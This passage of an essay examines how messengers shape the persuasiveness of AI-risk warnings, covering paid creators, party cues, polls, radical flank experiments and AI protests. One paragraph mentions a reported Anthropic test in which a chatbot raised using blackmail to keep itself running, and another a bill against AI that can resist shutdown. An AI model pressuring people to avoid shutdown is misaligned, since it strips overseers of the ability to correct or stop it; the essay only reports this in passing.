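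In *When Celebrities Speak* (2019), Vivi Alatas, Arun Chandrasekhar and colleagues separated the effect of a celebrity's endorsement from the effect of the celebrity's audience size. They persuaded 46 prominent Indonesian people and organisations to promote vaccination on Twitter. Sometimes the celebrity wrote the tweet, and sometimes the celebrity retweeted one by an ordinary user. When followers shared these messages, the next readers saw the celebrity's name only if the celebrity had written the tweet. Those readers were far more likely to like or retweet a message with the celebrity's name on it. Citing a source for the information made messages spread less. The researchers found only suggestive evidence that the campaign changed what people believed.

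If warnings about AI work the same way, a famous name will get them shared more widely without necessarily making them more convincing. Campaigners might also be tempted to leave out the references that would let a careful reader check the warnings.

### Creators who take money to talk about AI

AI safety groups now fund some of this outreach. The Philadelphia Inquirer reports that the Future of Life Institute has funded 30 media projects on AI safety, and that its application form mentions plans to spend $100,000 a month. The Frame Fellowship in California supported about a dozen experienced creators for eight weeks, on condition that 60% of their posts were about AI's effect on society. Some had previously made videos about climate change or romance novels.

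A fellow who accepts those terms will post about AI whether or not it is dangerous, so the videos' existence isn't evidence of danger. The money doesn't change whether the facts and arguments in them are sound. The fellows can also reach people who would never listen to a safety researcher. Janet Oganah, who was born in Kenya and lived most of her adult life in London, has a TikTok audience that is about 70% women and includes many people from the African diaspora. She mostly talks about AI and jobs. John Sherman, a former television producer who runs a non-profit that warns about AI, wants many more such messengers. He told Transformer that the movement needs "regular people" speaking in their own communities, because strangers with their own jargon won't persuade anyone.

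Whoever funds them, creators also have an incentive to get views. Drew Spartz made a YouTube video about a test at Anthropic in which a chatbot raised the idea of using blackmail to keep itself running. The video flopped until he replaced "blackmail" in the title with "murder", after which it reached 10 million views. The murder came from a detail in Anthropic's paper. But if creators always emphasize the most frightening true detail, regular viewers will get a lopsided picture of the research even when every video is accurate.

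A paid video may reveal little about its presenter's beliefs. The campaign group ControlAI sponsored an episode of *SciShow*, a programme by Hank Green, one of YouTube's best-known science presenters. The episode drew 1.8 million views. Green told The Philadelphia Inquirer that he takes a range of views seriously but personally leans toward thinking "it's silly to think AI would kill us". Viewers can learn about AI from the episode, but it isn't evidence that Green expects a catastrophe.

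Telling viewers about a payment generally makes them more sceptical. *A Meta-Analysis of the Effects of Disclosing Sponsored Content* (Martin Eisend, Eva van Reijmersdal and colleagues, 2020) combined 61 papers and found that disclosure helped people recognise advertising, made them more resistant to it, and lowered their opinion of the source and the brand. Most of that research concerns commercial products. When a charity pays for a warning, viewers may be more forgiving because it has nothing to sell, or more offended because they thought the presenter was sincerely afraid.

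Hiding the payment would be riskier because opponents are already looking for it. The investor Marc Andreessen has dismissed such outreach as "propaganda" funded by "unaccountable dark money", according to Transformer. A creator who named the sponsor at the start can easily answer that charge, but not the suspicion that someone else chose the subject.

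## Politicians and party loyalty

Voters may suspect a politician of speaking for a party, but the party's supporters often see this as a reason to agree. A party cue is information about which party or politician backs a position, and people use it as a shortcut in judging that position. Most voters don't have time to study a bill on farm subsidies, so they look at who supports it. If they have no settled view, they tend to adopt their own party's, and they may turn against an idea they would otherwise have liked because the other party supports it.

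Following a party's position is a sensible shortcut for many political questions. People usually choose a party because they share its values, so a Democrat who knows only that most Democrats in Congress back a tax bill can make a fair guess at whether she would like it. Shared values help much less with questions of fact. Whether people could control a superintelligence doesn't depend on anyone's views on taxes, and most senators have to rely on experts for the answer, just as their voters do.

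### Cohen's welfare experiment

Cohen's *Party Over Policy* (2003) reports the best-known experiments on party cues, which he ran with American students. For the first, he picked 48 liberals and 31 conservatives who felt strongly about welfare, and told them he was studying memory for current events. Each read a made-up newspaper report about a proposed state welfare programme.

Some students read about a plan at least as generous as any in the country. It paid a family with one child almost $800 a month, plus full medical insurance, food stamps, help with housing and two years of college tuition. Others read about a plan at least as harsh as any in the country, with $250 a month, partial medical insurance and a lifetime limit of 18 months. In half of the reports, 95% of House Democrats and 10% of House Republicans supported the plan. The other half reversed the percentages. They all then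 rated the plan they had read about from 1 (extremely opposed) to 7 (extremely in favour).

| Plan and supporters | Liberal students | Conservative students |
|---|---|---|
| Generous, backed by Democrats | 5.22 | 2.38 |
| Harsh, backed by Democrats | 5.70 | 3.00 |
| Generous, backed by Republicans | 3.75 | 6.13 |
| Harsh, backed by Republicans | 2.55 | 4.86 |

Liberals liked a harsh welfare plan from Democrats much better than a generous one from Republicans, while conservatives preferred the generous Republican plan. In a second experiment, liberal students who read about the plans without party information preferred the generous one, rating it 4.75 against 3.31 for the harsh one. So they could tell which plan fitted their principles, but stopped using those principles once they knew where the parties stood. Students who said they knew a lot about welfare followed their party as much as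 the others did.

In a third experiment, conservatives who knew the parties' positions read as carefully as those who didn't and remembered about as many details, so laziness doesn't explain why they followed their party. A fourth found that a party's support changed both what students assumed the policy was like and whether they approved of it. If the same happens with AI, a party could influence both what its voters think the danger is and what they want done about it.

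The students denied this, rating the influence of what "the typical Democrat or Republican believes" at 3.25 on a scale from 1 to 7, and the details of the plan at 5.71. Pollsters therefore can't find out how much party matters by asking people why they hold a view.

Cohen also found, though he hadn't predicted it, that each party was more persuasive when it took an unexpected position. This is the advantage that counter-stereotypical messengers are supposed to have. With Republican backing, the generous plan averaged 4.94 and the harsh one 3.70. With Democratic backing, the harsh plan did better, though that difference could more easily be due to chance.

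Cohen's samples were small, and he chose committed partisans and told them that almost all Democrats were on one side and almost all Republicans on the other. Democrats and Republicans in Congress are not nearly as divided along party lines over AI.

### Weaker effects with more information

Later experiments have mostly found that party matters less when people know more about the policy. Two experiments published in 2011 suggested that people seldom know much about a policy, but that when they do, the information affects their attitudes at least as much as party cues do. In two large experiments with American adults, Tappin and Mckay (2026), in *Estimating the causal effects of cognitive effort and policy information*, found that giving people details of a policy weakened the effect of party cues, but getting them to think harder did not. NOMIS Foundation's *Policy over party* (2026) adds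 that the size of the effect varied by issue, and that some people may use the details to work out which position suits their group rather than to judge the policy independently.

Party cues also have less effect in ordinary news than in made-up reports. Skytte tested 70 real articles about political proposals on 12,177 Americans, with and without their party cues, and found that the cues had mostly modest effects. According to PoliSciData's *Real News, Weak Party Cues*, real articles contain more detail about the policy and vaguer signals about who supports it.

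Experiments can also underestimate the effect of party cues, because participants may already know where the parties stand. That is less of a problem with AI. In an NBC News poll of 1,000 registered voters, reported in March (The Washington Times, 2026), 20% thought Republicans were better on AI and 19% thought Democrats were. Another 33% thought neither party was good, and 24% saw little difference.

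The public also knows little about the technology. In *Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue*, Battiston, Boffa and colleagues (2026) asked people in the United States, Germany and Italy how chatbots such as ChatGPT work. Given three options, only 24% chose the correct one, prediction, which is worse than random guessing. A clear signal from a party leader could therefore shift opinion more on AI than on an issue voters have argued about for decades.

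### Bernie Sanders' name

In a June 2026 experiment, Verasight asked 1,690 US adults about a proposal to make AI companies transfer half of their stock to a fund owned by the American public. Senator Bernie Sanders had proposed the idea, but Verasight named him to only some of the respondents, chosen at random. Naming him lowered support from 69% to 64% overall and from 59% to 48% among Republicans.

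The overall gap could be chance. If each version went to about 845 people, the standard error of the gap, a measure of how much it would vary from one sample to another, is:

√(0.69 × 0.31/845 + 0.64 × 0.36/845) ≈ 0.023, or 2.3 points

A gap of 5 points is slightly more than twice the standard error, so it would normally be statistically significant. But pollsters weight their samples to match the population, which adds uncertainty. Verasight's stated margin of error is 2.8 points, compared with 2.4 for a simple random sample of the same size. Increasing the standard error in proportion brings it to 2.7 points and gives the gap a 95% confidence interval of just below zero to about 10 points.

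The 11-point drop among Republicans is less likely to be due to chance, even though it comes from fewer people. If Republicans were about 40% of the sample, the drop has a 95% interval of roughly 2 to 20 points and would lower total support by 4.4 points, nearly the whole gap. So Sanders' name seems to have put off Republicans without attracting many other people, though Verasight gave no figure for Democrats who saw it.

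The plan is about who owns AI companies, not whether AI could kill anyone. Sanders calls himself a democratic socialist, so Republicans who saw his name may also have reasonably suspected that the plan involved more government control than the question mentioned. They couldn't learn from his name whether an AI could escape its developers. Still, 48% of Republicans supported his plan to take half of some very valuable companies, so party loyalty was far from the only thing they considered.

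### Candidates who oppose AI companies

*The Artificial Politics of Artificial Intelligence* (Toscano and Stone, 2026) tested candidates identified by party instead of a named politician. It surveyed almost 6,200 Americans for the Institute for Family Studies, a think tank that had campaigned to keep states free to regulate AI. Each respondent considered a Democratic or Republican congressional candidate with one randomly chosen position on AI. Both Trump voters considering Republicans and Harris voters considering Democrats favoured candidates who would make AI companies liable for harm to children.

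A Republican candidate can apparently take on AI companies without alienating Republican voters. However, nearly everyone is against harming children, and Toscano and Stone didn't test a candidate who warned of extinction. They also acknowledge that people are poor at predicting their own votes.

They also asked voters about quotations without naming the speakers. Among these voters, 44% agreed with Senator Josh Hawley, a Republican, that AI works against "the working man, his liberty and his worth". Only 35% agreed with David Sacks, who was President Trump's AI adviser at the time, that the country should remove red tape to help its companies win.

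### Who has warned and who has resisted

Sanders has been the most prominent American politician to warn about superintelligence. He and Greg Casar, a Democratic congressman from Texas, announced a bill in early September 2026, shortly before Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic. Common Dreams reports that the bill would permanently ban AI that surpasses human thinking and can resist attempts to shut it down. It would also halt advanced AI development until a new federal regulator writes safety rules.

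Sanders does not claim expertise and cites the fears of the people who build AI. He has attacked large corporations throughout his career, so a sceptic can say he would oppose AI companies even if their products were safe. Ted Cruz's call for guardrails is harder to explain that way. Britain's Labour prime minister, Andy Burnham, has called for nations to agree that humans must always keep control of AI. A head of government who wants investment in AI has some reason to avoid frightening people about it.

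Trump has been the most powerful opponent of both the warnings and AI regulation. He called fears of AI going rogue a "hoax", and in December 2025 he signed an executive order against state AI laws. CSIS's *Targeting State AI Laws Undermines, Rather than Advances, U.S. Technology Leadership* describes a task force whose only job is to challenge such laws, and steps to withhold broadband money from states whose laws the administration considers onerous. Republican leaders in Congress had already tried and failed twice to block state regulation.

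Many of Trump's supporters disagree with him about regulation. According to Politico's *Job losses, China threats split GOP on Trump's AI agenda* (2026), only 13% of people who voted for him in 2024 said the federal government should leave AI to the market. About three-quarters wanted either strict regulations or broad principles for companies. Nathan Sanders and Bruce Schneier complained in *As the US Midterms Approach, AI Is Going to Emerge* (March 2026) that few leaders were taking a strong stand on AI. If they were right, Trump's voters had formed their views without much guidance from other Republicans. A party's cue can have little effect on voters who already have an opinion, even when it comes from a president they like.

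### Whether the parties are moving apart

In most polls on AI, the parties are still close together. Cobb County Courier's *Poll finds bipartisan agreement on a key issue* describes a University of Massachusetts Amherst poll that covered the future of humanity. Others covered risk in general or particular rules. Fort Worth Star-Telegram's *How do Democrats, Republicans feel about AI?* reports one of these, by the AI Policy Institute, a group that favours regulation.

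| Poll | Answer counted | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---|---|---|
| University of Massachusetts Amherst, 2025 | AI will threaten the future of humanity | 60% | 53% |
| Pew Research Center, June 2025 | More concerned than excited about AI in daily life | 51% | 50% |
| Eom and colleagues, October 2025 | AI is very or extremely risky for society | 49% | 47% |
| Verasight, June 2026 | Independent experts should review the most powerful models | 91% | 87% |
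| AI Policy Institute, mid-2026 | The government should formally review advanced models before release | 76% | 64% |
| Annenberg, June and July 2026 | The government has done too little about AI | 80% | 58% |
| Data for Progress, September 2026 | Support for the Sanders and Casar bill | 72% | 63% |

The later gaps are mostly larger, but the later polls asked about government action instead of danger. Democrats usually want more regulation of business than Republicans do, so some difference is normal. Annenberg's question also invited people to judge the Trump administration. Tech Brew (2025) reports that 54% of Republicans but only 36% of Democrats trusted the US government to regulate AI effectively. The pattern was reversed for the European Union, which 54% of Democrats and about a third of Republicans trusted to do so. Even Annenberg's 22-point gap is modest for American politics, where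 ScienceBlog's *Most Americans Think AI Will Make Their Lives Worse* puts the usual gap at 65 to 76 points.

Repeated polls suggest that Democrats are becoming warier of AI relative to Republicans. In Pew's survey, Democrats were more enthusiastic about AI than Republicans in earlier years, but the parties were nearly tied in 2025. In YouGov's surveys, the rise in worry about AI ending humanity came almost entirely from liberals, who are now 17 points more likely than conservatives to be concerned.

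*Support for AI Development* (2024) reports on a repeated poll in which average support for developing AI was higher among Republicans than Democrats from December 2024 onwards. Its author suggests that people may be more comfortable with a powerful new technology when their own party is in power. The timing fits, since Republicans had won the presidency and both houses of Congress in November, although Trump had not yet taken office. If that explanation is right, the gap could reverse when a Democrat becomes president.

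Trump's enthusiasm for AI may also have reassured Republicans, as Axios (2026) suggested in May. In its poll with Harris, 44% of Republicans and 35% of Democrats said their opinion of AI had become more positive over the past year. People often misremember what they used to think, so this is weaker evidence than a poll that asks the same question each year. None of these polls can separate the effect of Trump's words from the effect of his being president.

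### Calling people "doomers"

A "doomer" is someone who expects AI to end in disaster, and the word is usually an insult. Super PACs, political groups that can spend unlimited money on elections as long as they don't coordinate with candidates, have brought it into American election campaigns. The Philadelphia Inquirer reports that super PACs backed by Meta, OpenAI and technology figures allied with Trump have used the word for the AI safety community, which they accuse of holding back American progress and promoting rules that would favour Anthropic. Sacks has since started his own AI super PAC.

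The label "doomer" can act partly like a party cue, even though no party owns the issue. It groups Hinton, Coxon, Yudkowsky and a worried voter together despite their differences, and encourages listeners to reject them all. It also makes a warning seem to come from the speaker's temperament, as if they would give it whether or not AI was dangerous. Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global affairs, went further and blamed "doomers" and their rhetoric for an attack on Sam Altman's home.

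The charge about Anthropic has some basis. Two of the AI safety movement's largest donors, Dustin Moskovitz and Jaan Tallinn, were early investors in the company. Daniel Kokotajlo denies that safety advocates are raising the alarm to help AI companies, but worries that many of them are too close to those companies. A donor's investment is a good reason to look carefully at the policies the donor favours, but not to dismiss people like Hinton, who don't work for Anthropic.

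Super PACs that attack "doomers" have a conflict of interest too, since the rules they oppose would apply to their backers. Merve Hickok, president of the Center for AI & Digital Policy, told the Inquirer that money going to both camps had polarised the field. She said policymakers now either embrace AI safety or, like the Trump administration, push back against it. She thinks this distracts them from AI's effects on civil rights.

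Nobody appears to have measured whether the label makes warnings less persuasive. Trump supporters' views on regulation suggest that the label hasn't persuaded most of them to leave AI unregulated. It may matter more to legislators, who have to worry about a super PAC's money.

### Early support from both parties

Many people who want AI regulation hope to recruit Republicans and Democrats before either party takes a firm position. If the first well-known politicians to warn about AI come from both parties, voters can't use party to decide whether to believe them. Each politician who speaks about the risk also makes it safer for colleagues to do so. Once one party has adopted the cause, politicians in the other party risk looking disloyal if they support it.

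State legislatures provide some evidence that advocates can win support for AI laws from both parties. *How New Issues Become Polarized* (Jacobson, Schiff and Schiff, 2026) draws on a survey of 129 state legislators from 44 states and a study of debates over AI laws in Idaho, Colorado and Illinois between 2019 and 2022. Both parties often supported these laws. Advocates brought in academics whom both sides found credible, proposed flexible rules, and avoided tying AI to subjects the parties were already fighting over.

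Cooperation later grew harder as AI became attached to issues that one party considered its own, companies lobbied in a more organised way, and legislators who had agreed on mild measures disagreed about tougher ones. This is discouraging for advocates of a pause or a ban, which are among the toughest measures. The study may also overstate how easy cooperation was, because Jacobson and colleagues chose only bills that had passed, and only about 2% of the legislators they contacted answered the survey.

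Others think a prominent politician can start the division just by taking up the cause, and climate change is their main example. In *Party Cues in the News*, Merkley and Stecula (2020) combined nearly 200 opinion polls with an analysis of news coverage to find out why Republicans had become more sceptical of climate science since the 1990s. Cues from party leaders, especially Democratic ones, were associated with changes in scepticism. A survey experiment with 3,000 Americans gave further evidence that the cues contributed to these changes.

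Merkley and Stecula argue that Republicans were reacting against Democrats who spoke up for the science. If they are right, a politician's sincere and accurate support can still damage a cause. Sanders' effect on Republicans in Verasight's experiment looks like a small example of this. Safety advocates who welcome his bill may lose Republican support because of it, though 63% of Republicans backed the bill in the Data for Progress poll.

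Only politicians can pass laws, so avoiding them isn't realistic. Political argument about AI also doesn't necessarily divide people. Battiston and colleagues showed some of their 11,418 respondents a fictitious political statement about AI and automation that named no party. A pessimistic statement raised the share who wanted politicians to act by 6.7 percentage points, and an optimistic one lowered it by 2.6. Each kind of statement had more effect on people who had started out with the opposite view, so the statements brought opinions closer together.

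Those statements were about jobs, and the researchers tested them in late 2024, before most of the disputes between Trump and the AI companies. But the results suggest that the party label divides people more than the argument does. Engagious similarly found that one account of AI risk appealed to both liberals and conservatives when it began with present problems such as jobs, data centres and harm to children.

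The climate evidence is the more worrying of the two because it covers ordinary voters' reactions over many years, while most voters probably never heard of the state laws that Jacobson and colleagues studied. It gives Democrats a reason to find Republican partners before they publicise a bill, but not a reason to keep quiet. Sanders introduced his proposal with another progressive. A joint bill with Hawley or Cruz would have given Republican voters much less reason to see it as the other side's idea, though they would still have heard Trump call the danger a hoax.

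## Activists and radical protest

Voters who judge a warning about AI by the party that supports it may also judge it by the protesters who do. If activists blocking an AI company's doors give the same warning as Geoffrey Hinton, people could see him as one of them or as a moderate by comparison. Either result would be a radical flank effect, in which a movement's more extreme groups change support for its moderate ones. Researchers call the effect positive when the moderates gain support and negative when they lose it.

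The sociologist Herbert Haines introduced the term "radical flank effect" in 1984. According to Social Change Lab, a research organisation that studies protest, he found that the presence of more radical Black organisations in the 1960s led white donors to give more money to moderate ones such as the NAACP. He counted Martin Luther King's organisation among the radicals, though few people would call it extreme today. In *Radical Flank Effects*, Haines defines radicalism by how legitimate outside audiences consider a group's aims, rhetoric and tactics, so a group can be radical in one decade and respectable in another.

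Activists can be radical in what they demand or in how they protest. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares want governments to ban superintelligence and back the ban with threats of military force, but they campaign through a book and public talks. The British group Insulate Britain had a moderate demand, better-insulated homes, but blocked major roads to press for it.

### Experiments with invented groups

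In *Radical flanks of social movements can increase support for moderate factions*, Simpson, Willer and Feinberg (2022) varied demands and tactics separately in two online experiments with 2,772 people. In the larger experiment, participants first read about a climate group that wanted either to phase out fossil fuels in cars and heating over 15 years or to end all use of fossil fuels within one year. Its members either held peaceful marches or damaged fuel companies' property and threw stones and bottles at employees' cars. Everyone then read the same description of a second group, which lobbied governments and held peaceful demonstrations.

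Support for the second group averaged 73.2 out of 100 when the first group had used radical tactics and 69.3 when it had not, a small difference of about 0.14 standard deviations. Willingness to act on the second group's behalf rose from 48.9 to 53.1. The first group's demands made no significant difference to either figure. Simpson and his colleagues think that the peaceful second group looked less radical next to the stone-throwers, so readers identified with it more.

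The radical groups lost support. In the other experiment, on animal rights, radical demands reduced support for the group making them about twice as much as radical tactics did. A group that makes radical demands can therefore lose support without helping its moderate allies.

*The Radical Flank* (Dasch, Bellm and colleagues, 2024) examined the effect of more serious violence. Its 485 British participants read about two student groups protesting against a university's plan to serve less sustainable food. The first group was always peaceful. The second was also peaceful in one version, but in another its members harassed passers-by and injured a security guard. Support for the first group averaged 3.36 on a seven-point scale when the second group was peaceful and 4.12 when it was violent, a difference of half a standard deviation.

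A parallel experiment with 455 Americans described a violent group that opposed fracking, whose members rioted and vandalised the mayor's house. This time the peaceful group's gain was only 0.16 standard deviations, which could easily be chance. The effect on the violent group was larger. Readers supported it less when it appeared beside peaceful campaigners than when it committed the same acts as part of an entirely violent movement.

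### Just Stop Oil's motorway blockade

During a real protest, people aren't given a description of a moderate alternative. In November 2022 Just Stop Oil, a British group that wanted the government to stop licensing new oil and gas projects, spent a week disrupting the M25, the motorway around London. Social Change Lab knew the dates in advance, so before and after the protests it had YouGov ask the same 1,415 people about Friends of the Earth, an older and much more moderate environmental group.

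*Radical Climate Protests Linked to Increases in Public Support for Moderate Organizations* (Ostarek, Simpson and colleagues, 2024) reports that support for Friends of the Earth rose from 50.3% to 52.9%, and tended to rise more among people who had become more aware of Just Stop Oil. The lead author of the 2022 experiments also co-authored this paper, so the two studies aren't entirely independent.

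The United Nations climate summit took place during the same fortnight and could have raised support for every environmental group. Social Change Lab replies that awareness of Just Stop Oil was associated with support for Friends of the Earth but not with support for climate policies, which is hard to explain if the summit caused both. This is a reasonable answer, but the implied effect is small. Each extra point of awareness was associated with 0.09 points more support for Friends of the Earth. Average awareness rose by 0.21 points, so the protests would account for about a third (0.02 points) of the 0.06-point rise in average support.

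Greater awareness of Just Stop Oil was associated with slightly lower support for climate policies, though this could have been due to chance. People who already disliked Friends of the Earth seemed to become slightly less supportive of the policies, while people who liked it became more supportive.

### Why the results differ

The largest experiment found that extreme protests did not benefit a more moderate climate group. In *Extreme Protest Tactics Reduce Support for the Climate Movement*, 8,001 French adults read about a peaceful march, the occupation of an office building, a blockade of public transport or damage to infrastructure. The more extreme the protest, the more it reduced support for the group responsible, willingness to join the climate movement and support for policies such as a carbon tax.

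Violence alone can't explain the disagreement. Dasch and colleagues described people getting hurt, yet their British moderates gained more than anyone else's.

How clearly people can tell the groups apart probably matters more. Simpson and colleagues presented two named groups within minutes of each other, and acknowledge that this makes a contrast more likely. With a longer gap, readers might remember that climate activists throw stones but forget which group did it. An Austrian experiment with 1,407 adults, *They're going too far*, supports this explanation. A moderate climate group benefited from the presence of radicals only when it publicly distanced itself from their actions, and gained nothing when it endorsed them.

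The audience's sympathies may matter too. In Dasch and colleagues' American experiment, the peaceful group gained support only among people who shared its concern for the environment. But the difference between those people and the other readers wasn't statistically significant, so this is weak evidence.

German news coverage provides better evidence of a split and suggests that the effects fade. Mayrhofer, Fassnacht and colleagues (2026), in *Radical climate protests shaped portrayals of moderate activists and reader attitudes*, used a language model to classify the opinions in 2,376 articles and 225,121 reader comments. They compared Fridays for Future, which mostly held authorised marches, with Last Generation, which blocked traffic. In months with more coverage of Last Generation, readers of left-leaning outlets wrote more favourably about Fridays for Future and readers of right-leaning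 outlets wrote less favourably. Over longer periods that pattern disappeared. People who comment on news articles are not typical of the public, but the study followed opinions over months, while most of the experiments measured them only minutes after participants read about a protest.

### Attention without the message

Disruptive protest is very good at attracting attention. *Assessing claims of counterproductivity of Just Stop Oil's civil disobedience* (Berglund, Davis and Finnerty, 2026) found that in April 2023 Just Stop Oil's small disruptions got more press coverage than a lawful climate march at least a hundred times the size of the group's largest protest.

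Much of this attention went to the protesters rather than their demand. In April 2022, 19 of 27 *Guardian* articles that mentioned Just Stop Oil clearly stated what it wanted. By June 2023, only two of 34 did. When Berglund and colleagues surveyed 250 people that summer, 83% had heard of the group, but only 17 people could describe its demand reasonably accurately. In a larger survey, 16% of the public viewed it favourably. It would be a serious failure for activists warning about AI if people remembered the disruption but not the warning.

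Unpopular protesters don't necessarily make their cause unpopular. Public concern about climate change stayed high throughout Just Stop Oil's campaign. A survey experiment by Philippe Joly of the Free University of Berlin found that people disliked obstructive protests but supported the activists' goals as much as before. Anthropocene Magazine's *the backlash paradox of radical climate protests* (2025) describes two experiments with Australian students and British adults, which found that extreme tactics damaged the activists' reputation but not the wider movement's.

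Stanford Graduate School of Business describes six experiments in which extreme protests made people identify less with the cause. The experiments covered movements including animal rights and opposition to abortion. The actions that get noticed also put people off, which the researchers call the "activist's dilemma".

Vandeweerdt's *Disruptive environmental activism (2023–2025) had mixed but mainly positive effects* compared 2,573 British adults who had each read one of 100 real news articles about disruptive environmental protests with 649 who had read none. In the preliminary results, readers were more likely to name the environment as a top national problem. Their support for environmental policies was 3% higher, from a base of 47%, but they were 5% less likely to call themselves environmentalists, from a base of 54%. This may be the most realistic of the experiments, because the articles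 included any hostility the newspapers added. The results suggest that one article about a protest can slightly increase support for a policy while making readers less likely to see themselves as the sort of people who protest.

### The groups that warn about AI

Most of the AI protest movement combines radical demands with lawful tactics. PauseAI, founded in 2023, is the best-known group and forbids its members to break the law, according to Transformer's *Will AI safety become a mass movement?*. Stop AI is smaller and practises civil disobedience.

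| Group or action | Demand | Tactics |
|---|---|---|
| PauseAI | A pause in frontier AI development | Marches and rallies |
| Stop AI | A ban on AI that improves itself | Blocking the doors of AI companies |
| Hunger strikers, 2025 | An end to work on superintelligence | Fasting outside AI companies' offices |
| Pull the Plug | Citizens' assemblies with legal power over AI | Marches |
| National Walkout, October 2026 | A freeze on AI development | Walkouts and rallies |

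If Simpson and colleagues' results apply to AI, combining radical demands with peaceful marches is a poor way to make moderates look better. The demands would make the group itself less popular, and the marches would not contrast with moderates' own tactics.

AI protests have drawn small crowds. Transformer's *‘Scream if you want to move slower!’* estimates that a London march organised by PauseAI and Pull the Plug in February 2026, Britain's largest AI protest up to then, had about 300 people at its peak. Many marchers came because of concerns about jobs, art or the water used by data centres, and only some speakers talked about extinction.

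PauseAI held another London march on 21 November. Mills (2026), in *Extinction Rebellion Targets Downing Street Over AI*, puts the turnout at around 1,000, while Anadolu Agency's *Rreziku i zhdukjes njerëzore* says hundreds. Two weeks later, hundreds more marched with Pull the Plug and the climate group Extinction Rebellion behind giant heads of Elon Musk and Mark Zuckerberg.

Online alarm does not reliably lead people to protest in person. Torrez (2026) reports in *'Stop the AI Race' rally outside Dreamforce in San Francisco* that about two dozen people attended the rally on 17 September, nine days after Jacob Coxon's resignation post.

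The October walkout had much broader backing. Irreplaceable's *National Walkout to Freeze AI* lists partners including the Women's March, the consumer group Public Citizen and the union National Nurses United. The same page quotes Evan Hubinger of Anthropic saying that AI could kill all humans. Protesters seldom have inside knowledge of AI companies, so it is sensible to quote someone who does. KQED's *‘Freeze AI Now’* (2026) reports that activists also wanted Congress to regulate AI, a much milder request than a freeze.

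Some protesters have broken the law. In August 2026 police removed 13 students from OpenAI's Washington office after a two-hour occupation (Wilkins, 2026, *Protesters Arrested After Storming OpenAI Lobbying Office*). On 19 November, Anthropic's first day of trading, more than 100 people gathered outside its headquarters, and police arrested at least four who had blocked the doors, including a co-founder of Stop AI. Pho (2026), in *S.F. protesters arrested at Anthropic HQ during IPO day*, writes that the protesters wanted to remind the public that the company had invoked the end of the world on its way to getting rich. The blockade gave Pho a reason to repeat the warning in Anthropic's prospectus, so at least one journalist reported the message along with the arrests.

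### Hunger strikes

In 2025 a handful of activists in California, Britain and India went on hunger strike against the development of superintelligence, addressing AI companies instead of governments. Michaël Trazzi, who fasted for a week outside Google DeepMind's London office, told the publication Transformer that a company can ignore a one-day protest, and that activists have to get its attention by coming back every day and "actually being annoying". He later organised a march in San Francisco to ask chief executives to commit to a pause if their competitors did the same.

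Hunger strikes resumed in November 2026. Pho met Elliot Callender, who was 22 and on the tenth day of a fast outside Anthropic (*From hunger strikes to human barricades*, 2026).

A long fast is strong evidence of sincerity, but a hunger striker who knows only what the public knows adds almost no evidence that the danger is real. The fast may still persuade people who think nobody really believes the danger is real.

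### The attack on Sam Altman's home

Early on 10 April 2026, someone threw a Molotov cocktail at Sam Altman's house in San Francisco. Transformer reports that police arrested a 20-year-old man who was allegedly trying to force his way into OpenAI's headquarters. He was reportedly carrying a manifesto that named other AI executives and gave their home addresses. He had written online about existential risk from AI earlier that year, and had reportedly posted 34 messages on PauseAI's public Discord server over a couple of years. Within two days, police also arrested two people for allegedly shooting at the house, but they reportedly had no connection to him.

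If the allegations are true, fear of AI was probably part of the motive. The allegations don't show that PauseAI encouraged the accused, because anyone could post on its server. The group said it "unequivocally condemns this attack and all forms of violence", and other people in AI safety also condemned the attack. Many of the jokes approving of it came from Reddit and Instagram users outside the field, who seemed angrier about billionaires than about superintelligence.

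Safety groups had distanced themselves from threats before. In late 2025 OpenAI locked down its San Francisco offices over a threat purportedly made by someone described as a senior member of Stop AI. Both Stop AI and PauseAI issued statements against violence.

The Center for AI Safety went further, parting ways with John Sherman, a former television producer, within weeks of hiring him to run its public engagement. Clips had emerged in which he said that the "proper reaction" to the AI race was to burn down the laboratories. Sherman said he regretted the language and had meant that people would want to shut the technology down. The Austrian results suggest that the Center was right to disown the remark publicly, though this can only help with people who hear about it.

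The April attack doesn't seem to have turned Americans against regulating AI, since large majorities in both parties still wanted independent reviews of the most powerful models when Verasight surveyed them two months later. The survey can't rule out a small loss of support, and Verasight didn't ask what people thought of the groups campaigning for such reviews.

### The dispute within the field

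In a 2025 report on AI, Social Change Lab favoured a broad protest movement. It complained that most advocacy had been "expert-driven, slow-moving, and disconnected from broader public energy", and argued that social movements suit a technology that changes quickly and unpredictably. Cathy Rogers, who co-wrote the report, told Transformer that radicals can draw attention to a subject so that "all boats rise", or damage everyone's reputation, particularly if they turn violent. She cited Insulate Britain as a success. Drivers hated its roadblocks, but Social Change Lab, based on its own research, credits them with making home insulation a prominent issue, after which more moderate groups won changes in policy.

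Joseph Miller, who leads PauseAI in Britain, takes hope from the campaign against the slave trade, which won over the British public quickly. But Parliament didn't ban the trade until 1807, 20 years after campaigners formed their committee, and activists who expect superintelligence within a few years can't wait that long.

The policy commentator Anton Leicht thinks a popular movement "exposes reasonable AI safety organisations to association with perceived crackpot protesters". He also expects it to adopt crude or unworkable proposals. Minh Nguyen, a former climate activist who now works in AI, has a similar worry about allying with people who oppose AI for other reasons. He thinks passionate campaigners with a poor understanding of the problem would overwhelm those who understand it. Rogers replies that experts underestimate how well the public can grasp complicated subjects.

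The experiments give only limited support to Leicht's fear of association, since moderates mostly gained a little or nothing from having radicals nearby. But none of the experiments involved AI, where conditions are less favourable for moderates. Friends of the Earth was well known long before Just Stop Oil existed, whereas probably few people could explain how the Center for AI Safety differs from PauseAI, or PauseAI from Stop AI. Opponents who call all of them "doomers" make them harder to tell apart. Simpson and colleagues warn that radicals could start to hurt moderates if opponents convince the public that the two are one group.

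The experiments also measured support for a moderate organisation. Hinton and Hubinger need people to believe what they say about AI, not to join or donate, and a protest could affect belief quite differently from support.

The nearest evidence on belief comes from Dablander, Sachisthal and Aron (2025), in *Out of the labs and into the streets*. They asked 2,856 Americans to read about a climate protest, which was either a legal march or an act of civil disobedience that ended in arrests. In some versions, an environmental scientist endorsed the protest or joined it. Taking part did not reduce the credibility of the scientist or of environmental scientists in general. Nor did it increase support for the activists or make their protest seem less radical. Scientists therefore seem to risk little credibility by joining a protest, but also to do little for it. AI scientists may risk more, because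 Americans trust them less than climate scientists.

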